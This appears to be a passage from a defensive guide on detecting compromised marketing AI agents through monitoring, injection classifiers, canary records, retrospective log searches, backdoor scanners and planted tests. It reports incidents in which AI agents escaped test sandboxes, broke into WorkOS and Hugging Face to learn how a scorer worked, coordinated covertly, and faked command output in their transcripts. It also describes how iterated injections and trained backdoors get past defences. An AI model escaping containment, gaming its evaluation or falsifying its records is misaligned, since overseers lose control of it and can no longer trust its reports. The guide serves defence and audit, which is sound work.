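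| Business results | Each day, compare advertising spending with the campaign plan | Within 10% of the plan on most days | 25% above the plan | Advertising prices rise before Christmas; a manager approves more money but does not update the plan |

A baseline can include activity from an existing compromise. If a thief was already copying 500 records a day when the retailer measured its baseline, the retailer would treat 1,500 lookups a day as normal. Comparing lookups with enquiries avoids this mistake, because 1,000 enquiries should not require 1,500 lookups.

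### Access signals and the WorkOS breach

The access rule would miss a thief who copies only 20 records a day. A location rule could catch that thief by sending an alert as soon as anyone uses the agent's token from an address not on the supplier's list. Its false alarms would come mostly from suppliers that change their addresses without telling customers.

After the Klue breach, FINRA advised brokerage firms to look for automated or high-volume queries and for token use that differs from normal operations. Some intrusions involve too few queries to trigger a rule based on volume. In a campaign that came to light in November 2025, attackers used connections between Salesforce and applications from Gainsight, which sells software for managing customer relationships. According to Microsoft, the attackers copied customer records in bulk. But at Sentry, a software company, they ran only a handful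 of queries on 23 October, which returned internal metadata and a few details about employees. Sentry found the queries in Salesforce's audit logs after it was notified the following month.

Unusual volume exposed a breach at WorkOS, which sells login software to developers. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) describes an internal tool that sales and marketing staff used to look up customer accounts. The tool combined records from the customer database, the support system and conversations with customers. Anyone on the internet could send requests to it, and it accepted a predictable credential that WorkOS had intended only for local development.

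The first confirmed unauthorised access took place on 25 October 2026. On 30 October the intruder copied records in bulk, with no limit on the speed of its requests. An employee noticed unusually heavy use of a connected system, and WorkOS traced many customer-database queries to the tool. The bulk copying had ended by then. WorkOS removed the tool from the public internet the same day.

The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from a test environment. A security researcher had been testing it with ARTEX, an open-source framework in which AI agents plan and carry out attacks. The researcher contacted WorkOS after the company published its first notice on 2 November. An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's records with WorkOS's logs, which is good evidence of who was responsible. The assurance that nobody else received the data depends on the researcher's word.

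The rise in queries revealed the bulk copying and led WorkOS to the right tool, but it could not reveal the access five days earlier, which presumably involved too few queries to stand out. A location rule might have caught that access, because an internal tool should receive no requests from outside the company, and a single one would have justified an alert. A rule flagging any development credential in a live system would also have been useful.

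WorkOS also depended on an employee looking at the right system, because its monitoring had not flagged the activity. It is now adding alerts for unusual access patterns, according to Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026).

Even a prompt alert can come too late. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) reports an attack in which an AI agent went from searching GitHub for leaked credentials to stealing data in five minutes. The retailer could therefore limit the agent's token to 500 lookups an hour. That would be enough for the busiest hour of the November sales, when about 300 enquiries arrive, but a thief would need more than eight days to copy a database of 100,000 customers.

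### Actions, content and business results

The action rule would have flagged the towel enquiry of 18 November as soon as the lead-handling agent listed customers, which it had never needed to do before. The email that followed would have looked normal, because the agent always replies to the enquirer.

An attacker could avoid this rule by having the agent look up one other customer with its usual search tool. To catch that, the retailer could check whether the customer in each search is the person who sent the enquiry. This check would cause more false alarms, for example when someone writes from a work email address about an order placed with a personal one.

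A record of the destinations the agent has contacted can be more useful than a list of those it is allowed to contact. A rule based on Salesforce's trusted list would have allowed the ForcedLeak request to the expired domain, whereas a rule that flagged domains the agent had not contacted in the past eight weeks would probably have caught it. The retailer should measure the baseline again after a model update, since the new model may choose tools differently.

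Links and discount codes are easy to check against a list. Competitor recommendations are harder to check because shoppers mention competitors themselves, and the chat agent may have to name one to answer a question. If the agent normally names competitors in 40 replies a week and never in more than 60, the retailer could set the alert threshold at 80. To catch the planted memory in the copywriting assistant, the retailer could count how often drafts name each outside website every month, which would show that the fabric-care website kept appearing.

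Attacks that try to change what an AI recommends may be more common than attacks that spread malicious links. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 38,675 web pages containing prompt injections, most of which had appeared on live websites. It classified 2,191 of the injections as attempts to override preferences and only 52 as attempts to spread phishing links. The pages came mainly from the traffic of an AI agent that browses the web, so the mix of attacks in a retailer's chat window could differ.

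Business results can reveal a compromise even if nobody anticipated the attacker's method. A thief who uses the scheduling agent to buy advertising will increase spending, whether through a stolen token, a changed setting or a hidden instruction. The retailer can see this spending without the supplier's logs, but it should check daily because a monthly invoice could arrive just as the supplier deletes the records of the earliest purchases.

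Unsubscribes are a weaker signal. If 0.2% of recipients usually unsubscribe, a campaign sent to 50,000 people should produce about 100 unsubscribes, and chance alone would rarely push the number below 80 or above 120. Real campaigns vary much more because customers like some offers better than others. The threshold for an alert should therefore be based on past campaigns, and it will have to be high.

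What customers complain about can matter more than how many complain. Fifty extra unsubscribes might mean the subject line was annoying. Three customers asking about an email the retailer has no record of sending would justify an investigation, although someone may have forged the retailer's address.

### Classifiers that look for injected instructions

An injection classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to contain an instruction aimed at an AI. The retailer could use one to check each enquiry before the lead-handling agent reads it. A classifier can also check the agent's replies for signs that an attack has worked, such as another customer's details. Some classifiers are small models trained for this task, and others are general-purpose models with a prompt describing what to look for.

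A separate check for injected instructions can help even if the agent runs on a capable model. Chen and colleagues tested 15 models both as agents and as detectors. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model detected the attack when its only task was to look for one.

Two papers from 2026 measured how well classifiers find such instructions. Chen and colleagues tested theirs on 9,175 pages containing an injection and on a clean copy of each. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) used 105,000 texts from 18 public collections. The table gives Fomin's results for instructions hidden in outside material, such as emails and documents, and Chen and colleagues' results for pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format. The converted pages resemble an enquiry more than full web pages do.

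| Classifier | Source | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 (Meta) | Fomin | 37.3% | 0.4% |
| LlamaGuard (Meta) | Fomin | 27.4% | 3.0% |
| ProtectAI Guard v2 | Fomin | 8% | 4.2% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Chen and colleagues | 94% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra with a detection prompt | Chen and colleagues | 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with a detection prompt | Chen and colleagues | 78% | 3.8% |

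We can calculate the sensitivities for Chen and colleagues from their published accuracy because exactly half of their pages contained an injection. BrowseSafe-Guard, for example, classified 93.2% of all pages and 92.6% of clean pages correctly, so it must have caught about 93.8% of the attacks.

A detector can have a low false-positive rate and still miss most attacks. Llama 3.1 8B, an older and smaller model, wrongly flagged 1.4% of clean pages in their original web format but caught only 11% of the injections. In Fomin's tests, by contrast, a detector from the company Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks of all kinds but also flagged 82.4% of harmless texts.

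The retailer's rates could differ from those in the table. The clean pages that Chen and colleagues used may be harder to judge than a question about towels, in which case the retailer would see fewer false alarms. But they trained and tested BrowseSafe-Guard on pages from the same collection, which probably makes its results look better. The rates also depend on the format of the pages. On the same pages in their original web format, BrowseSafe-Guard caught 98% of the attacks with a false-positive rate of only 1.35%.

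Fomin tested how a detector handles unfamiliar material by training it on all but one of the collections and running it on the one left out. When training and test texts came from the same collections, the detector rated a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless text 99.6% of the time. On unfamiliar collections, this fell to 91.2%. The detector is Fomin's own, and the paper compares it with others. Fomin works for Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, but the drop is an unfavourable result for Fomin's detector.

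Small changes to a detection prompt can also have a large effect. Fomin gave one model four prompts for spotting injections. With the least sensitive prompt, the model caught 11% of injections and had a false positive rate of 1.4%. With the most sensitive, which told it to act as a security analyst, it caught 93% and had a false positive rate of 18.9%. That prompt also led it to flag 91% of the harmless emails in one collection. A retailer that wrote its own prompt would have to test it on several hundred real enquiries before relying on it.

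Small classifiers cost less to run than general-purpose models. Chen and colleagues report costs of about $0.18 per 1,000 pages for BrowseSafe-Guard and $19 to $181 for the leading general-purpose models. At those rates, checking 200,000 interactions a month would cost $36 with BrowseSafe-Guard and roughly $3,800 to $36,000 with the general-purpose models, although most enquiries are shorter than a web page and would cost less.

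The attackers in these tests did not adjust their wording to get past the classifier, and attackers who do are much more successful. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) summarises two studies from 2025. Zhan and colleagues tested eight defences and got past all of them more than half the time, and Nasr and colleagues got past twelve defences more than 90% of the time. Attackers who can study a defence closely have an advantage that a stranger filling in the retailer's form would not have.

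A stranger can still use an agent's replies to improve an attack. Chen and colleagues tested injections on seven models working as agents, and the original wording succeeded on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. When other AI models rewrote each failed injection based on the agent's response, with up to 64 attempts in total, the success rate rose to between 31% and 95%, depending on the model. An attacker who did this through the retailer's enquiry form might send dozens of similar messages, so an alert for near-identical enquiries could catch some attacks that the classifier misses.

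### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 20 of the retailer's 200,000 monthly interactions are malicious, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It catches 18 of the 20 attacks, but it also flags 1% of the 199,980 harmless interactions, or about 2,000. Less than 1% of its alerts are therefore real attacks.

The false-positive rate has to be far lower before most alerts are worth reading. At 0.01%, the classifier would flag about 20 harmless interactions along with the 18 attacks, and 47% of its alerts would be real. Improving sensitivity would help much less, because a classifier that caught all 20 attacks but still had a 1% false-positive rate would produce 2,020 alerts, 99% of them false.

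None of the classifiers in the table comes close to 0.01%. With PromptGuard 2's measured rates, the retailer would get about seven real alerts and 800 false ones a month. BrowseSafe-Guard would find 19 of the 20 attacks but raise 14,800 false alerts. Akinrele and Gowda (2026) similarly warn in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* that even a modest false-positive rate can make a detector unusable, because harmless text often makes up most of what a real system receives.

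Detectors also raise many false alarms on live data. To build their collection, Chen and colleagues started with about 1.09 million pages that a classifier or a set of keyword patterns had flagged in an AI browsing agent's traffic. Three AI models then voted on each page, and only 5.3% received enough votes to count as injections. Even if all of these had come from the roughly 603,000 pages that the classifier flagged, only about one in ten of its flags would have been correct.

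Checking 2,000 alerts a month at two minutes each would take 67 hours, the same as reading 1% of all interactions. Someone with that much to read will probably start closing alerts without checking them properly. The work would also uncover few successful attacks, because 20 attempts a month would lead to only one success about every seven weeks at the 3% success rate assumed earlier for injections.

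The retailer could reduce false alerts by requiring two signals before raising an alert. If 1% of harmless enquiries trigger the classifier and, independently, 1% lead to an unusual action by the agent, only 0.01% do both, which would reduce false alerts from 2,000 a month to about 20. In practice there would be more than 20, because a long and complicated enquiry is more likely to do both. The combined rule would also miss successful attacks that the classifier did not recognise, so a serious action, such as listing customers, should trigger an alert by itself.

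The software could also respond to a flag without involving a person. When the classifier flags an enquiry, the agent could answer it without access to the customer database. A false positive would then give a customer a less helpful reply but would not take up an employee's time. The retailer can still log the classifier's scores in case it needs them for a later investigation.

### Canary records

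A canary record is a fake customer record or credential that nobody should use. The lead-handling agent has no reason to open a fake customer's record, because that customer never writes in. If somebody uses the agent's token to retrieve that record, they are probably copying or exploring the database.

To set this up, a member of the retailer's security team adds 50 fake customers to the database of 100,000. Each fake customer needs a plausible name, order history and creation date, and gets a separate email address that the retailer controls. The team keeps the list of fake customers outside the database, so a thief cannot use it to avoid them, and excludes the fakes from mailings and sales reports.

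The team then writes a rule that alerts a named person whenever a query returns one of the 50 fake records. For this to work, the database has to log which records each query returns. Someone should open one of the fake records to make sure the alert arrives.

The fake customers' email addresses can reveal a theft that does not appear in the logs. Nobody outside the retailer and its suppliers should know these addresses, so a message to one of them suggests that someone has copied the customer list and is using or selling it. This works even if the theft happened at a supplier whose logs the retailer cannot see. If the retailer puts different fake customers in the data it sends to each supplier, the address that receives the message will show whose copy leaked.

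The retailer can plant a fake access key in the same way, for example in an old support note. The key should open nothing, but any attempt to use it should trigger an alert. A fake key might have detected thieves like those in the Drift breach, who searched customers' data for keys, but only once they tried to use it.

Canary records cause few false alarms because ordinary work rarely involves them. A classifier can wrongly flag any of the 199,980 harmless interactions in a month, but none of those interactions should retrieve a fake customer. The exceptions are jobs that read the whole database, such as backups and exports, and searches that happen to match a fake customer's name. The retailer can exempt the few accounts that run those jobs, but it would then get no alert if a thief used one of those accounts.

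The chance of catching a thief depends on how many records the thief copies. If a thief copies 1,000 of the 100,000 records at random, each canary has a 99% chance of not being copied. The chance that none of the 50 canaries is copied is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%, so the retailer has about a 40% chance of getting an alert. The patient thief who copies 20 different records a day would have an even chance of triggering an alert after about ten weeks and a 98% chance after a year.

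Recent reports suggest that attackers' AI agents interact with decoys. Microsoft said that decoys reduced the attack traffic reaching real systems, according to Help Net Security. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* describes decoy servers run by Amazon that imitated the interfaces of popular AI models. Between 3 October and 5 November 2026, these servers captured requests from AI agents that contained records of the attackers' own campaigns. These decoys were mostly aimed at attackers looking for systems to break into, so the results do not show how often a fake customer record would catch a thief who already has a working token.

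Thieves also do not always choose records at random. The hidden instruction in the towel enquiry requested the five newest customers, which would not include a fake customer created last spring. A canary record would not help either if an attacker tricked the chat agent into revealing one particular shopper's address.

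## Searching for a compromise that has already happened

Monitoring and canary records can warn the retailer only of events after they are set up. To find an earlier compromise, the retailer has to search the records it already has. Suppose it begins this search of its marketing AI on 1 December 2026. The table lists the steps in order. A finding is anything that the system's owner cannot explain as normal work, or a gap in the records that limits what the search can establish.

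| Step | What counts as a finding |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the period and the systems | A tool or connection that is missing from the AI register |
| 2. Preserve the logs | Missing days, deleted records or a broken hash chain |
| 3. List hypotheses | A kind of compromise that no surviving record could reveal |
| 4. Review tokens and permissions | A token, administrator or permission that nobody can account for; use of a retired tool's token |
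| 5. Examine past queries and outbound connections | A customer lookup or email that matches no enquiry; use of a token from an address the supplier does not use |
| 6. Compare prompts, settings and stored memory with approved versions | A difference that nobody approved, even if someone later reversed it |
| 7. Sample transcripts | A conversation in which the AI followed an outsider's hidden instruction |
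| 8. Check supplier notices | A breach at a supplier while it held the retailer's tokens or data |
| 9. Decide | An unexplained finding from steps 4 to 7 that a second, separate record supports |

### Preparing the search

The retailer decides to search the twelve months from 1 December 2025 to 30 November 2026, which is long enough to cover an intrusion as long as the five-month one at Salesloft. The supplier of its copywriting assistant has kept only three months of logs. The retailer should not shorten the search to match, because the board would not learn that nobody could check the other nine months.

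The team first copies the logs that will expire soonest. On 1 December, the scheduling agent's records go back to the start of November, and the retailer loses another day of records each day it waits. It should also ask every supplier in writing to stop deleting its records until the search is over. Nobody should edit a prompt or reinstall an agent until the copies are made, unless an intruder is still active.

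METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had to investigate a theft in this way (METR, 2026). In March 2026, one of its researchers was running an AI-written web application on a rented server, and a flaw in the application silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the server, asked an AI agent there for the key to METR's account with a model provider, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The provider had given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill to draw attention to the theft. METR's staff were also used to heavy traffic and spurious errors from their own experiments.

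Once METR realised that the usage did not come from its own work, it revoked all of the researcher's access, stopped the server and copied its disk. It replaced every credential on the server and copied the researcher's laptop before wiping it. Replacing only the stolen key would not have been enough, because the attacker had added a second way into the server. METR's security consultant, Calif, then checked the findings and carried out its own compromise assessment.

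If the retailer finds a thief using a token, it should revoke the token at once. It should not delete the agent's account, because the supplier might delete the activity log along with it.

Each hypothesis should name a kind of compromise and the record that would reveal it. For example, the team can test "Someone changed the returns policy in the chat agent's system prompt" by checking the supplier's change history, but "Someone has tampered with the chat agent" is too vague to test. If the supplier has no such history, the team lists the hypothesis as untested in the final report.

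### Examining the records

For the token review, the team exports the list of granted tokens from the customer database, the email system and the shared storage. It asks each token's owner what it is for, who approved it and when the tool last needed it. The token for the tool that the marketing assistant tried and forgot counts as a finding even if she remembers it when asked, because the team still has to check who has used it since her trial.

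Searching the queries over a long period can reveal a theft that daily monitoring misses. A thief who copies only 20 customer records a day leaves thousands of lookups over a year that match no enquiry. If the team groups all unmatched lookups by internet address, those from genuine repeat customers will come from the supplier's own servers, while the thief's probably will not.

The team can also count how often the lead-handling agent called each of its tools and start with the rarest. "List customers" would appear once, on 18 November, and lead the team to the enquiry about towels. To check outbound connections, the team lists every address an agent emailed and every web domain in its output, and again starts with those that appear only once or twice.

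The team has to check every version of the system prompt, the settings and the brand library's style rules from the period. A quick comparison of today's system prompt with the approved copy would miss a change that an attacker has since reversed. For example, someone might have added a false discount to the chat agent's prompt on a Friday and removed it on Monday. Lists of saved memories often have no old versions, so the team can check only what is there now.

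Reading transcripts at random is an inefficient way to find an attack. If 20 of a month's 200,000 interactions are malicious, a random sample of 2,000 has an 18% chance of including any of them. The team should mainly read conversations it has reason to suspect, such as those with a rare tool call, an unusually long reply or text addressed to an AI.

A smaller random sample is still worth reading, because it may contain a kind of attack that nobody thought to look for. But if 300 random transcripts contain no attack, the team can conclude only that attacks probably affect fewer than 1% of interactions, which could be nearly 2,000 a month.

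Supplier notices may have gone to people who have changed jobs, so the team searches old mailboxes as well as suppliers' websites. It also asks each supplier whether an intruder could have reached the retailer's tokens or data at any time in the twelve months. A supplier that answers "no" may still have had a breach it has not discovered. A breach notice gives the team dates and addresses to look for when it returns to the queries, but it does not prove that anyone used the retailer's token.

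### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

An AI agent's records can be slow and difficult to review. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 groups between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face recovered these from logs on a service that the agents had used to run code. At two minutes per action, one person would take almost 15 weeks of full-time work to read them all. Most of the actions failed, according to Fortune (2026), so a reader also has to pick out the ones that mattered.

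Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log, which took hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The commercial models it tried first were unusable because their safeguards blocked its requests, failing to distinguish an investigator's from an attacker's. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download), and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. The retailer could test in advance whether its own AI tools will analyse attack text, and check whether its contracts allow it to give them customer data.

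The actions did not reliably reveal the motive. Hugging Face inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), whose investigators could read the agents' reasoning at OpenAI, found instead that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They already knew how to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 agents had joined the attack, coordinating through a message board they had improvised.

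Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI risks. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). If the average was only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, reading them all at 250 words a minute would take more than 30 working years. The investigators instead used AI agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI.

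These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only partly check. According to Redwood Research's version of the report, the agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The retailer's team should therefore open the original record behind any finding from an AI tool. The tool will also read any hidden instructions in the enquiries, so it should have no access to email or the customer database.

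Some of the transcripts were unreliable. The agents had learned to run one command while appearing to run another, and about 7% of the transcripts contained results faked in this way. In one test, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but subtle ones would have been harder to spot.

The investigators' findings also depended on how their transcripts were selected. OpenAI first gave them about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later added a set of 1,196 that included every transcript matching a simple search for use of the message board, and the investigators substantially revised their report. To estimate what was still missing, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their transcripts for the action that had created each one. They concluded that the transcripts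 covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The retailer can run the same check by picking 100 emails at random from its sent-mail log and looking for each one in the lead-handling agent's activity log. If all 100 are there, the activity log is probably missing fewer than 3% of the emails. If ten are missing, the team has to find out why before it relies on that log.

OpenAI also had earlier warnings, according to its technical report. In May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the research network, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software store, and OpenAI blocked that route before resuming tests two days later. It detected the activity behind the Hugging Face attack only on 19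 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A retrospective search should therefore include old alerts that staff investigated and closed, because several alerts considered together may point to a compromise that was not apparent from any one of them.

### What anyone can check in the model itself

Someone who can alter a model's training can give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that starts when a particular phrase, called the trigger, appears in the input. The retailer's chat agent might answer normally until a shopper types a certain nonsense phrase, and then approve any refund. The steps above would find such a backdoor only if somebody had already used it.

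A company that runs an open-weight model itself can start by comparing the hash of its model file with the one the publisher lists and scanning the file for ordinary malware. A matching hash shows that nobody changed the file after publication, but the published version may already have contained a backdoor.

Scanners for backdoors are improving. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), a paper by Microsoft researchers, describes one that relies on the fact that models with backdoors tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and has it generate text under 510 different settings. It then looks for phrases that recur in the output and tests each as a possible trigger. A real trigger tends to dominate the model's attention, make its output less random and change its reply.

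The researchers tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that produced a fixed reply. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few clean models, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 20%. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when given the trigger. The table compares its detection rates with those of two scanners from 2025, BAIT and ICLScan, in the researchers' own tests.

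| Models with a backdoor | BAIT | ICLScan | *The Trigger in the Haystack* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M (6 models) | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B (6) | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (12) | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The BAIT figures cannot be shares of 6 or 12 models (92% is 12 out of 13), so that comparison is only approximate. The researchers also created nearly all the backdoors themselves, in models much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

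The scanner depends on memorisation, which may be weak. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on a backdoor they had trained and found little evidence of memorised examples. Their own method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then compares the two models on other prompts. A large difference suggests that the suspect model is doing something the ordinary prompts did not reveal. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. Prompts close to this trigger also stood out, which would give an investigator a clue. However, the researchers had deliberately included some prompts close to the triggers, and an investigator with a less suitable collection might see nothing.

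An attacker who knows how a scanner works may be able to defeat it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) examined model files without running them and found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. The method failed on all eight models that Khilar then trained to evade it, and their backdoors still worked every time. Khilar also cites mathematical proofs that, for some kinds of network, an attacker who builds the model can hide a backdoor that no practical examination of the files would detect.

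*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviewed several years of research funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, and concluded that detecting trojans in large language models remains an unsolved problem. It also found that models can develop weaknesses similar to trojans by accident during training. A scanner's alarm is therefore a reason to stop using a model, but it does not prove that anyone tampered with the model.

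The retailer cannot use any of these methods, because they all need access to the model's files or its internal activity. A customer of a hosted model can only send text to the supplier and get text back. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) confirms that its scanner does not work on models available only in this way. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases, and trying 1,000 a second would take almost 4,000 years. Partial triggers sometimes work, which would shorten the search, but the retailer would still have to recognise the hidden behaviour when it appeared.

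The retailer can ask its suppliers which model each product uses, who holds the files, and whether anyone has compared their hashes or scanned them. Its own report should state that it did not examine the models.

### What a negative result is worth

If the search of the copywriting assistant finds nothing, how much that should reassure the retailer depends on how likely a compromise was beforehand and how sensitive the search is. Suppose 1,000 retailers search a system like this one, 100 of them (10%) have a compromise, and the search finds 60% of compromises. It finds 60 and misses 40. The 900 retailers without a compromise also find nothing, so 40 of the 940 negative results (4.3%) are wrong.

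With p as the starting chance and s as the sensitivity, the chance of a compromise after a negative result is

p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)] = 0.1 × 0.4 ÷ (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%.

If the logs cover only three of the twelve months, the search can find only compromises that left traces in those months. Its sensitivity falls to a quarter of 60%, or 15%, so it misses 85 of the 100 compromises. The chance of a compromise after a negative result is then 85 ÷ 985, or 8.6%. The retailer learns little from that result, even if the team worked just as hard.

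Both the 10% and the 60% are assumptions, and nobody has measured either for marketing AI. The starting chance strongly affects the result.

| Starting chance | After a negative search with full logs (60% sensitivity) | After a negative search with a quarter of the logs (15%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 28.6% | 45.9% |

The last row might apply to a retailer whose supplier has just announced that thieves took many of its customers' tokens. Even if a good search found nothing, the chance that the retailer had been compromised would still be more than one in four, so it should replace its tokens anyway.

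The 15% is also right only if each compromise leaves its traces at a single moment, equally likely to fall in any month. A thief who copied records every day throughout the year would also have left traces in the surviving logs. If half of the compromises that began before September had continued into the logged months, the sensitivity would be about 38% and the remaining chance about 6.5%. But if an intruder deleted the missing logs, the gap is itself a sign of a compromise and the calculation does not apply.

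The calculation also assumes that the team rules out every false lead. If the search wrongly reported a compromise at 5% of the 900 unaffected retailers, it would produce 45 false findings alongside the 60 real ones. The negative results would be almost as reliable as before, but only 57% of the positive ones would be correct. The decision in step 9 therefore requires a second record.

Repeating the same search on the same logs adds little, because it will probably miss the same things. If a second search, also with 60% sensitivity, tended to miss compromises for unrelated reasons and also found nothing, the chance of a compromise would fall from 4.3% to 1.7%. To get below 1% with a single search, the retailer would need a sensitivity of about 91%.

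### Wording the conclusion

The retailer should reach a separate conclusion for each system, and sometimes for different parts of the period. Only three conclusions are justified.

| Conclusion | Example |
|---|---|
| Compromise found | "On 18 November 2026, text in an enquiry caused the lead-handling agent to email five customers' details to an outside address. The agent's log and our sent-mail log both show this. We are still checking for similar emails." |
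| None found within a stated scope | "We found no compromise of the copywriting assistant between 1 September and 30 November 2026. We checked its tokens, settings, saved memories and style rules, and read 300 transcripts. We did not examine the underlying model." |
| Cannot be determined | "We cannot determine whether anyone misused the scheduling agent's access to customer data before November 2026, because the supplier has deleted the records. Invoices for the year show no unplanned advertising." |

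The list leaves out "We have not been compromised" because no search can establish it. A company that has never looked can truthfully say "We have no evidence of a compromise", so that statement is only informative with a description of the search. For the copywriting assistant, the retailer should add that it cannot determine what happened between December 2025 and August 2026, except for changes to the style rules if their version history goes back that far.

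In its first notice, Hugging Face separated its findings by how certain they were. It confirmed that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and credentials, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, and said it was still assessing whether the incident had affected customer data. METR drew a similar distinction after a second incident, in which a flaw had made some sensitive data accessible through a public website. It said that the data could have been taken but that it believed nobody had done so, because an attacker would have had to find the flaw and download the right records without causing a single error message.

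The report should carry a date, because later evidence can change its conclusions. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes how Hugging Face had to correct its account of how long the attack lasted. The agents' whole campaign took about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems. If the retailer's supplier announces in January that it was breached the previous summer, the team should reopen the search with the new dates and addresses, using the logs it copied in December.

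## Testing and auditing whether detection works

The retailer had to assume a sensitivity for its search, and it does not know the sensitivity of its monitoring. It can measure both by staging harmless incidents and counting how many its team notices, which is more than most audits require.

### Three questions an auditor can ask

An auditor can ask whether a policy exists, whether the control it describes operates, and whether that control finds compromises. A control is any rule, task or technical measure meant to reduce a risk. For example, the retailer's policy might require the owner of each AI tool to review its token permissions every three months and remove any the tool does not need.

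| Question | Evidence | How the answer can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does a policy exist? | The approved document, its date and the name of the person responsible | Nobody may follow it |
| Does the control operate? | Dated records of the last four reviews, the token list used in each, and a log of the permissions that owners removed | Owners may approve every token without looking |
| Does it find compromises? | The result of a test in which someone adds a suspicious token before a review without telling the reviewers | The test may be easier than a real case |

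The auditor should also interview the people who carry out the reviews, because leaders and practitioners can disagree even about whether a policy exists. In a survey by SANS (2026), which trains security professionals, half of leaders believed their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed.

To check that the control operates, the auditor should export the token list from the customer database herself. A review of 38 tokens is incomplete if her list shows 40. Four reviews that removed nothing are harder to interpret, because the permissions may have been in order or the owners may have approved them without checking.

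A test can show whether reviewers notice unfamiliar tools. A tester registers an invented tool called Campaign Sorter, gives it a token that can read only fake customer records, and waits for the next review. If nobody asks what it is, the reviewers would probably also miss a real tool that a marketing assistant tried and forgot.

### Planted tests

A planted test is a harmless simulated incident that someone places in a live system without warning the monitoring team. It differs from a drill, in which participants know they are practising, and from a penetration test, which mainly looks for ways to break in.

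The retailer needs a coordinator outside the monitoring team. Before each test, she writes down what she will do, who or what should detect it, and the deadline after which it counts as missed. She carries out the test and records whether anyone noticed, who, and when. The table shows invented results for four tests.

| Test | Noticed | After | By whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enquiry tells the lead-handling agent to look up a fake customer | Yes | 4 minutes | Security analyst, from a canary alert |
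| At 02:30, the coordinator uses the agent's token from an address that is not on the supplier's list | Yes | 6.5 hours | Security analyst, from an overnight alert |
| A new style rule in the brand library asks for the word "meadow" in every draft | Yes | 9 days | Copywriter who found the drafts odd |
| The scheduling agent buys $20 of advertising that is not in the campaign plan | No | 30-day deadline passed | Nobody |

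The last column matters because the copywriter noticed the style rule by luck. If she had been on holiday, it might have stayed in the library for weeks. The retailer should count her discovery separately from those that came from alerts, or it will overestimate how well its monitoring works. The advertising test failed because the alert goes off only when spending is 25% above the plan, and $20 was far too little to trigger it.

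Planted tests do not measure false alarms. A team that reported every enquiry as an attack would pass every test, so the retailer should also count the alerts the team raised over the same period and how many of them were false.

The coordinator has to be reachable at all times, because staff who think a test is real may shut down the chat agent or start writing to customers. Until she confirms that an incident is a test, they should treat it as real. She should also get the supplier's permission, since the supplier could mistake her use of the token for theft. She should keep her records so that a later investigator does not mistake her tests for an intruder's work.

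She can test a retrospective search in much the same way, by planting incidents several months before the search begins.

### What 30 successful tests show

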